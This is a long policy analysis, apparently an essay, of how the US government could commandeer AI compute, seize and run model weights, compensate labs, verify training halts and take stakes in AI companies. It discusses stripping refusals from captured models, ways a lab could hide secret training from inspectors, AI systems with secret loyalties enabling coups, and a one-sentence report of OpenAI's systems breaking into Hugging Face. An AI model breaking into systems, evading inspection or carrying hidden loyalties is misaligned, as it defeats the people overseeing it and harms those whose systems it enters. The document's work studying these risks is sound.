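By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government could therefore reach most of it with orders to five companies. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs in the table probably used less than half of the computing power then in operation. Much of the rest was used to choose advertisements and social media posts or to serve smaller AI developers. A government that only needed chips could take them from those uses instead of from the labs.

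Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and also rents all of Colossus 1 in Memphis from SpaceX, which runs a competing AI lab. If officials ordered Anthropic to hand over Colossus 1, it could give up its rental contract but not the building.

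Sites abroad are harder to control. American officials can give orders to an American cloud company, but its data centre in Norway is subject to Norwegian law. Norway could claim the chips for itself or forbid the company to obey. If a foreign company owned the site, American officials might have nobody to give orders to. They could partly avoid the problem by taking more chips from sites in the United States. If a company had 1 million chips, 200,000 of them abroad, officials who needed 300,000 could take 37.5 per cent of the chips in the United States instead of 30 per cent of the chips at every site.

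This matters less for now because most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. According to Epoch, Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### Thirty per cent of a company's chips for six months

Calder AI, an invented lab, rents the equivalent of 1 million H100s from Harbour Cloud, an invented American cloud company. The Defense Department wants 30 per cent of them for six months to search military software for flaws. That is 300,000 chips for 4,380 hours each, or about 1.3 billion chip-hours. An H100 on a long contract cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025, and rental prices rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. At $2 an hour, the department's share is worth about $2.6 billion.

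An order for 30 per cent of Calder's chips would have to specify whether that means a fixed number or a share that grows with the fleet. Calder may be growing as fast as OpenAI, whose computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, Calder's fleet would double in six months, and 30 per cent of it would rise from 300,000 chips to 600,000. If the order fixed the number at 300,000, the government's share would fall to 15 per cent.

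The type of chip matters as well. Amazon's Trainium chips probably drew about half the electricity in Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and engineers have to adapt software written for Trainium before it will run on Nvidia's chips. To train a large model, the department would also need chips close together on a fast network and about 350 megawatts of power, a third of what New Carlisle can draw. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that the president has divided his powers over priorities and allocations among six agencies. The Commerce Department would handle the chips and the Energy Department the electricity.

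eCFR's *Allocation Actions* sets out three kinds of allocation order that the Commerce Department can issue. A set-aside would require Harbour to reserve 300,000 chips for rated orders it had not yet received. A directive would require it to move those chips from Calder to the Defense Department. An allotment would cap the number of chips Calder could use for a particular purpose, such as 200,000 for research. Harbour could not raise its prices or change its terms because of any of these orders.

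| | Priority order | Allocation | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The government gets its computing, and Harbour decides which unrated customers give way | Officials can decide which customers give way | Officials run Harbour's data centres |
| Cost to the government | About $2.6 billion | About $2.6 billion if it uses every chip, less if some stand idle | Payment for the use of the whole business, plus at least the losses that officials cause |
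| Legal risk | Low, because Harbour already rents out chips | Higher, because courts have rarely examined the power | Highest, because the DPA does not allow seizure |

A set-aside could shift some of the cost to the companies. Suppose the department reserves 300,000 of Harbour's chips but uses only 200,000. It pays about $1.75 billion for the chips it uses, and Harbour loses the $0.88 billion or so that the idle chips would have earned. The allocation rules do not compensate Harbour for that loss. Harbour could sue, but the gold-mine owners lost a similar claim.

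Calder would suffer under any of the three. The DPA protects Harbour from claims for damages when it breaks a contract to obey a government order, so Calder could not recover its losses from Harbour. Suppose Calder used half its chips to serve customers and half for research, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. If it kept all the chips that serve customers, it would have 200,000 chips for research instead of 500,000, a cut of 60 per cent.

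Calder's best objection to an allocation would be that officials had singled it out. The regulations require officials to distribute allocation orders fairly among suppliers and not to make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The regulations also allow allocation only when priority orders would not be enough or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. If the government spread its claim over the five real labs in the earlier table, it would take only about 5 per cent of each lab's computing power.

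A priority order is the obvious choice for a government that only wants computing power. Allocation becomes useful when several agencies and companies need the same chips and the government has to divide them, as it divided steel under the Controlled Materials Plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests keeping the allocation power for an emergency. Seizure adds little unless Harbour refuses to cooperate, and officials would need another statute for it, such as the Selective Service Act.

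The government could also buy its own chips. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that a president could use the DPA to start a public cloud even if Congress did not fund one through the usual process. A priority order with Nvidia would not take away chips that labs were already using. The government would still need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, will cost a total of $58 billion and, when complete, have computing power equal to about 1.8 million H100s.

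### Copying the weights

A large model's weights can be copied quickly, unlike the data centers that run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under 15 minutes. If officials only want to use Calder's model, they can take a copy and leave the company running. That does Calder little harm unless the government gives the copy to a competitor or lets someone steal it.

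Getting sole possession of the weights would be much harder. Calder would have copies on the servers that handle its customers' requests, in backups and on researchers' systems. Cloud companies may have copies too, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services. Officials would have to find every copy and have it deleted, and they could never be certain they had found them all. If a foreign intelligence service had already stolen the weights, it would still have them after officials took Calder's copies.

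Even sole possession would not stop competitors from distilling the model, unless the government also stopped Calder from selling access to it.

A hostile takeover would create a security problem, because an employee who expected one could copy or delete the weights. Officials would therefore want to cut off the staff's access before announcing anything, but those employees keep the model running and know where the copies are. The June 2026 export order created a similar problem by barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from Fable. If Calder encrypted the weights and only a few people held the keys, officials could seize the file and still be unable to open it.

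The government would also have to guard every copy of the model weights it made for itself. Agencies that already run AI models on classified networks could protect a copy reasonably well, but this would be harder if they shared it with a dozen contractors.

### Running and retraining a captured model

Officials who had the weights file would still need chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. If each pair of servers can handle 200 users at once, serving 100,000 simultaneous users would take 500 pairs, or 8,000 chips. That is a lot for one agency, but less than 1 per cent of what Calder rents.

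They would also need software to divide the model among the chips and feed it requests, and, for long tasks, programs that let it open files and run code. Safeguards can also be separate from the weights. For example, someone who took only Fable's weights would not have the classifier that Anthropic added in June. A small team of experienced engineers could probably assemble all this, and it would be much easier with Calder's own code and a few of its staff.

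Changing the model is harder than running it, but how much harder depends on the change. Outside researchers have removed refusals from openly published models with modest further training. A government with the weights and some capable engineers might do the same to Calder's model without the company's help, although the result could be less reliable. Training a successor is a far larger job that requires a huge number of chips and the researchers' know-how.

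jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, makes this the main objection to seizing a lab. The writer, who worked on the technical side of one, imagines the government gradually forcing a company to cooperate. Officials get an existing model, but within a few months competitors have better ones. They then compel the company to retrain its newest model without refusals, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their departure slows other projects. Investors and customers lose confidence, until the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

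The scenario is invented, so it shows how a takeover could fail but not how likely that is. Its best support comes from Power Jets, whose engineers left soon after the British government bought the company. Researchers at AI labs can leave even more easily, because many are rich and competitors want to hire them. Officials would have some influence over researchers on work visas, but threatening to send them home is a poor way to get their help.

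jhallard also offers a good reason to think the problem may shrink. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and a company that depends on 15 executives and a large number of AI systems would be easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers. A government that waited might then be able to take over a lab and still have a working one. It would still need the cooperation of whoever understood and directed the automated systems.

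### Payment for trade secrets, patents and copyright

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but the law is less settled for information than for physical property such as coal mines. LawAI describes a trade secret as information that gives a company an advantage because competitors do not know it, and model weights fit that description. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. A patent requires a specific invention.

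The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research on pesticides to get permission to sell them. The agency could use that research when it considered competitors' applications, and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but Monsanto's claim to payment depended on when it submitted the research.

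| When Monsanto submitted its research | What the law had promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for research marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with advance notice that the agency could use and disclose research | No |

Suppose Calder gives officials its weights for safety testing under a written promise of secrecy, and they pass the weights to a competitor. Calder would have a strong claim, much like Monsanto's for the middle period. The claim would be weaker if a law had warned labs that the government might share whatever they submitted. Officials who took the weights without Calder's consent could not use such a warning as a defence, because Calder would not have chosen to submit them, as Monsanto chose to submit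 its research in return for permission to sell.

The case would be harder if the government kept its copy to itself. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because of the advantage it gives over competitors, and a secret copy might leave that advantage intact. Calder could answer that it sells access to its model and had lost a sale. It could probably claim a licence fee, but would struggle to claim the value of the whole model.

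If officials published the weights, they would destroy the secret. Musser cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure wiped out the property, while the other weighed the companies' losses and reasonable expectations against the nature of the government's action. With so few decisions, neither Calder nor the government could be confident of the result.

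Even a company with a strong claim might not be able to stop the government from taking its weights. In *Monsanto* the Court refused to block a lawful taking when the owner could sue for payment afterwards. It also approved a system that required companies to go through arbitration before suing. Musser recommends something similar for AI, because courts are less likely to strike down a whole law if it gives companies a way to get paid. The government might also argue that it owed nothing because it had acted in an emergency, an argument courts sometimes accept.

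Congress has already provided for payment when the government uses patented inventions or copyrighted work. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent owner can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" if it uses the invention without a licence, but cannot stop the use. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with the government's consent. The law has a similar provision for copyright, which could cover the code that Calder's engineers wrote to run the model. It does not cover trade secrets, so Calder would have to seek compensation for the weights under the Fifth Amendment.

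When an inventor applies for a patent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office withhold it and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. The agency can offer up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest, much as the government could under the Lever Act.

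This would affect Calder only if it applied for a patent, such as one on a new training method. Labs seldom need to patent what makes their models good, and the Act does not let officials demand methods or weights that a company has kept to itself.

### A rental formula and a market price

Suppose the government seized all of Calder and offered its owners rent under the 1918 railroad formula, the average of three years' operating income. Calder's accounts look like those of a fast-growing lab that spends heavily on research.

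| Year | Revenue | Running costs | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $8 billion | −$4 billion |
| 3 | $16 billion | $19 billion | −$3 billion |

The average is a loss of $3 billion a year, so the formula gives no rent. jhallard describes labs as trading at about 25 times revenue, which would value Calder at $400 billion. An 8 per cent annual return on that value, if the owners asked for it, would be $32 billion a year, or $16 billion for a six-month seizure.

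The railroad formula was reasonable for an old industry with fairly steady traffic. It makes little sense for a company such as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The market price is also a poor guide to six months' rent, because investors who pay 25 times revenue are paying for profits they expect many years later. If the government returned Calder in good condition, its owners would still have most of those profits ahead of them, but they might not if its best researchers had left and competitors had overtaken it.

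A court would probably try to determine what a willing tenant would pay to use the business for six months. Nobody rents a frontier AI company, so both sides would have to rely on experts, who could easily disagree by billions of dollars. If months of threats had frightened investors, the government would also have affected the price. American courts generally ignore changes in value caused by a planned taking, but Calder would have to separate the effect of the threats from that of ordinary bad news.

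The same problem would arise if officials took only the weights. A licence to use them inside one department might cost $200 million, the size of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. If officials instead published the same weights and Calder's value fell from $400 billion to $150 billion, its owners would claim $250 billion in compensation.

### Getting output and stopping training

Most wartime controls were meant to increase a company's output, but a government worried about dangerous AI might want a lab to stop training new models. The closest precedent is the American gold-mine closures, though officials there still wanted the miners to produce something else.

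A customer can check fairly easily whether it is getting the compute or model weights it ordered. The Defense Department could run a standard program on its 300,000 chips and compare the speed with what Harbour had promised. It could also compare hashes, short codes that change if any part of a file changes, to confirm that its weights were the same ones Calder's customers used. A company's effort is harder to measure. If Calder had to retrain its model for the military, officials could test the retrained model, but they might not know whether a willing company would have done better.

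The legal basis for a halt is also less certain. A directive can order a company to stop producing something or using a facility. LawAI suggests that the government could, in theory, make unlicensed labs prioritise other work over dangerous frontier models, but calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Defense Production Act. Two recent examples involved attempts to increase supply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators. In October 2026, the Trump administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

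The Commerce Department's rules are another obstacle, because they allow allocation only for shortages that affect national defence. Officials who restricted chips because they thought a model was too dangerous to train would not be responding to a shortage. The department could rewrite the rules, but it would then have to defend a broader reading of the Act in court.

Inspectors could easily verify a complete shutdown by cutting the power to a data centre and watching the meter. But Calder's customers would lose the service, so the government would more likely forbid training and let the company keep answering requests.

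That kind of halt is much harder to check from outside. Epoch finds large data centres with satellite images, building permits and, in some cases, thermal images, and can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. These methods can find a building the size of New Carlisle, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Suppose Calder is allowed to run 500,000 chips for its customers but secretly trains a model on 20,000 of them. Those 20,000 use about 23 of the 580 megawatts it is drawing, an amount that daily changes in customer demand could easily hide.

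Inspectors inside the data center could better tell whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while small groups of chips can answer customers independently. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups, read the records of what each chip had run, and rerun a random sample of jobs to check the records. They could still miss some training. In one common kind, a model attempts many problems and engineers then adjust it according to the results, and the attempts look much like ordinary customer use.

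The government could also record the hashes of all Calder's models on the day the halt began. If Calder later released a model with a hash that matched none of those recorded, the model must have changed since then. This would not detect changes to a model that Calder did not release, but secret training would involve many employees, any of whom could report it.

A halt would also have to cover the right companies. If it applied only to the five leading labs, others could still rent a great deal of computing capacity. Orders to the big cloud companies would cover more of that capacity, since those companies could refuse to rent large connected groups of chips to anyone. But the orders would not stop a company that owned a data centre abroad.

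## Arguments for and against government control of AI companies

President Trump said in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he would not nationalise the leading AI labs but might take shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Some forecasters think national security concerns will push the government further, whatever a president says. Some on the left want public ownership for its own sake, while free-market critics think even a small stake would be a mistake.

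### Forecasts of government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought start-ups could not keep their model weights from Chinese spies, and that such a powerful technology would need a military chain of command. He also argued that a project well ahead of China would have time to slow down for safety. He expected the labs to join more or less willingly and end up working with the Pentagon much as large defence contractors do, rather than being seized by soldiers.

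Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued the same year that the government would gain control through many smaller measures, which it called "soft nationalisation". Officials might station permanent representatives in the labs, demand board seats or require a licence for large training runs. The group thought full nationalisation unlikely because American policymakers believe competition keeps the country ahead, and because several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion. If smaller measures met the government's security needs, it would have little reason to buy the companies.

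The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how governments could take control of AI labs in stages. Officials would first demand information about models, then require permission for some releases. Later they would bring the labs into classified work and give them priority for chips and electricity. In this account, an outright takeover would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials learned about too late.

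The events of 2026 fit the gradual forecast better, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. The government set up a voluntary system for seeing new models early and blocked two of them with a letter, but it did not take over any lab. The gradual forecast is also much easier to satisfy, since almost any new rule counts as a step towards control.

According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. His remark is weak evidence that he would support such a project, since he does not expect it to happen, but he has also pressed the government to accept shares in AI companies.

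### The case for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the labs made their models from humanity's books, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He proposes that each large AI company pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares, which would give the public half of the company. The government would get votes and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions that hurt people, and the public would share in the profits. He points to Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, and to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

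*'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) describes the bill Sanders introduced in June. It covers AI companies with annual sales above $200 million and creates a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to represent the public. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion in shares and earn a 5 per cent dividend. That would be $350 billion a year, enough to send $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans. But if private shareholders received the same dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable. The bill had no cosponsors in June.

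Sanders would pay shareholders nothing, whereas Britain paid the owners of Short Brothers the market price. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters. The companies would surely argue that the government was taking property without compensation, whatever Congress called it. They could also argue that the transfer was a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Another weakness is that the president would nominate the people who cast the public's votes, and they might help a president who wanted to misuse AI.

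Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for going further than Sanders and argues that executives who expect their products to destroy people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) is more concerned with danger than with money. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Ackerman, the public cannot tell whether the labs are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Either possibility is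 a good reason to let outsiders inspect the labs, but not evidence that officials would run them more safely.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, opposes both outright government ownership and smaller government stakes. Thierer argues that people find out which ideas work by letting companies compete. He says that if the government owned part of AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were acceptable. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

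The history of Power Jets supports his argument, since the British government bought the company and two years later stopped it from developing engines for production. But the argument is weaker against a passive government stake of a few per cent, which need not give officials any say. It also won't persuade someone who thinks competition between labs is the danger, because labs that fear losing a race have a reason to skip safety tests.

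Americans' dislike of AI may help advocates of public ownership, but it does not mean most Americans agree with them. Stan reports that Time's interviewers told Trump that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres. But people who object to data centres may object just as much to government-owned ones.

### Equity stakes and their legal basis

The stakes Trump and the industry have discussed are much smaller than the one Sanders wants. Axios' *Trump* (2026) mentions 1 to 5 per cent. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In late November Trump said he had thought about taking a share of Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). He had not raised the idea with the company.

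His model is Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, in which the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in August 2025. Under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, the government had promised Intel money for building plants in the United States. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that officials paid some of this money early and released Intel from many of its promises in exchange for the shares. According to the article, this probably complied with the letter of the law but violated its spirit, since Congress had meant the money to pay for factories.

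Almost no statute expressly authorizes the government to take shares in exchange for a grant or a permit. The administration apparently relies on broad wording that does not forbid it. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring chip companies to give the government shares or the right to buy them, but the Senate never adopted it. A critic could cite this as evidence that the administration lacks the power, as Justice Frankfurter cited Congress's refusal to grant a seizure power in the steel case. The comparison is imperfect because the amendment would have made stakes mandatory, and Congress may still be willing to allow them without requiring them.

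The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may set a firmer limit, because it allows an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises the acquisition. That could stop officials from buying a majority of a lab, but it is less of an obstacle to a 5 per cent holding. Sanders's bill would avoid the problem because it would itself be the authorising law.

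The legal question may never reach a court, because a company that has agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to sue. Lawfare contrasts such companies with the steel companies of 1952, which did sue. It says some companies may agree under duress, and expects a lawsuit if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts or licences. An AI lab that needed an export licence to sell its best model would find it hard to refuse such a demand.

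A stake also gives the government a reason to want the company to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion, and its regulators want to delay a new model by six months. If the delay cut the lab's value by a tenth, the government's shares would lose $5 billion.

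Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small government stake can still be worthwhile, because citizens would share in the gains and companies would gain some public trust. He would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights and keep the fund independent of the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The company would get no protection from competition law, safety rules or bankruptcy. These conditions would remove most of the conflict of interest, but they would also give up the control that Sanders wants. They are especially important because labs can lose so much money. Fortune (2026) described a stake in companies burning through tens of billions of dollars a year as a disguised bailout.

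A golden share gives a government control over a company without much financial interest in it. The U.S. government took one in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the firm, and the share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving jobs or cutting planned investment. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* on proposals for similar shares in AI companies, which would let governments veto decisions that threaten public safety. The value of such a veto would depend on who decided what counted as a threat.

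### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies met Trump and signed a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, outside audits and security measures, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a court cannot enforce a moral duty. An AI company that holds back a model because of an audit could also lose customers to its rivals, the same problem that made the railroads' voluntary coordination fail in 1917.

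Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027. Under its charter, the force is to look for ways to improve the government's response to incidents using existing powers, so it might not propose new powers. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks.

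On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, also wants to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration.

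### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's forecast raises the question of whether a single project would be safer than several competing labs. Suppose three American labs each have a model they want to test for another six months. Each may release its model early because it fears the others will. If the government merged the labs, it could order the extra tests without worrying that a domestic rival would release first.

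Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agreed that a merger would end the race among Western labs, but thought it might make the race with China worse, since a large American government project would look more threatening. They were also unsure how a merger would affect security. A single project could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it might attract more determined spies. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because no other lab would have comparable systems. Mainly for that reason, they tentatively concluded that it would be a bad idea.

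Hadshar and Davidson's argument is strongest while several labs remain closely matched. If one private lab pulled far ahead, keeping the government out would also leave power concentrated, in the hands of unelected executives.

### The Manhattan Project as a rival precedent

People who expect a government AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Army took charge in 1942 and had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The government owned the main plants, but private companies and universities ran them. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. No atomic industry existed at the time, so the Army did not have to take one over.

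The law that followed, the Atomic Energy Act, is more relevant to AI. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Japan surrendered. It gave a civilian commission control of the programme and made the government the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Private owners were entitled to compensation. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons, and the secrecy rules could cover discoveries that private scientists had made without government help.

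Congress thus gave the government a lasting peacetime monopoly over a dangerous technology, which it had not done with any of the businesses Roosevelt seized. It later loosened the monopoly, letting private companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. Supporters of AI control can reasonably cite this as evidence that a permanent law can be relaxed over time.

But the government had already paid for nearly everything it kept in 1946, and the bomb had no private customers. AI labs have private investors and customers around the world. Enriching uranium also takes enormous plants, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on rented chips.

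The record on secrecy is also mixed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. That weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a government project would keep its secrets, though a private project might have leaked more. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off Britain, which had helped build the bomb, from American nuclear information, and Britain then built its own bomb. An AI project that shut out allies could similarly push them to build rival systems.

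### Control without a war

Railroad strikers gave way to the Army while soldiers were in combat, but a government that took over AI companies might have only a rivalry with China to justify it. Supporters can answer that Congress can authorize government control of an industry in peacetime, as it did with the Atomic Energy Act, and that Truman lost the steel case mainly because no statute authorized the seizure.

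That deals with the legal problem better than the political one. An accident might make people more willing to accept control. Khaleej Times reports that voters were already pressing members of Congress to slow AI down, and that their fears grew after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in July. But in wartime, owners' complaints looked selfish beside the sacrifice of millions of conscripts, and an accident would not bring conscription.

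### A disputed danger

In 1943 nobody doubted that the country was at war, but people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Thierer thinks people call for political control of every major technology, while some of the researchers who build AI think it could kill everyone. A government cannot wait for them to agree, but it can still compare the cost of acting with the harm it might prevent. Suppose delaying new models for a year would cost $100 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent might well support the delay, but someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent should not, because the delay could lower it by at most half a percentage point.

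Officials can also be badly wrong in a real emergency, as they apparently were about the gold mines. That is a good reason to start with testing and compulsory reporting, which cost companies relatively little and let officials find out whether they need to do more.

### Restraint instead of output

Companies that produced more for the war got paid for it, but a lab that stops training on government orders loses business and, like the gold mines, may get no compensation. The government could make up for the loss with other work, as it did for the carmakers. It could pay the lab to search public software for flaws or to do safety research.

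It is much less clear that the government wants restraint at all. CoinGape quotes Trump as saying in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and the purpose of Clayton's task force is to keep the country ahead in AI. If officials with those aims took over a lab, they would be more likely to speed up its work than slow it down.

### Power over courts and voters

After the government seized coal mines in 1943, it still needed miners, and John L. Lewis used that to win them a raise. Advanced AI could remove this kind of check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. Refusal would matter less if AI systems could do those jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties,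 and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. A president with that kind of control over AI might ignore a court ruling against a seizure.

This difference weakens the wartime analogy more than the others do, because Congress, the courts and the voters eventually ended the takeovers. The best reply is that the same systems would be just as dangerous under private control. The head of a lab could also build in a secret loyalty, and voters can't remove him. Davidson and his colleagues want governments and companies to watch each other. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. Their proposals require substantial government oversight but are hard to combine with a government monopoly.

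### An emergency with no clear end

Wars end, even if nobody knows when, so Americans could expect to get their factories back. AI may keep improving for decades, and officials could always say that the next model was more dangerous than the last to justify keeping control. Some wartime projects also outlasted the war. During the First World War, the government began building a dam and explosives works at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. According to Kim, Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for them, and the site's history led to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that still exists.

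Congress could set an end date for government control instead of waiting for the danger to pass. A law might let officials control a lab for 18 months and require both houses to vote for any extension, much as Britain's Parliament had to renew emergency powers each year. Those who wanted to keep control would then have to make the case for it. But letting control expire would not undo everything, because an agency might keep a copy of the company's model weights.
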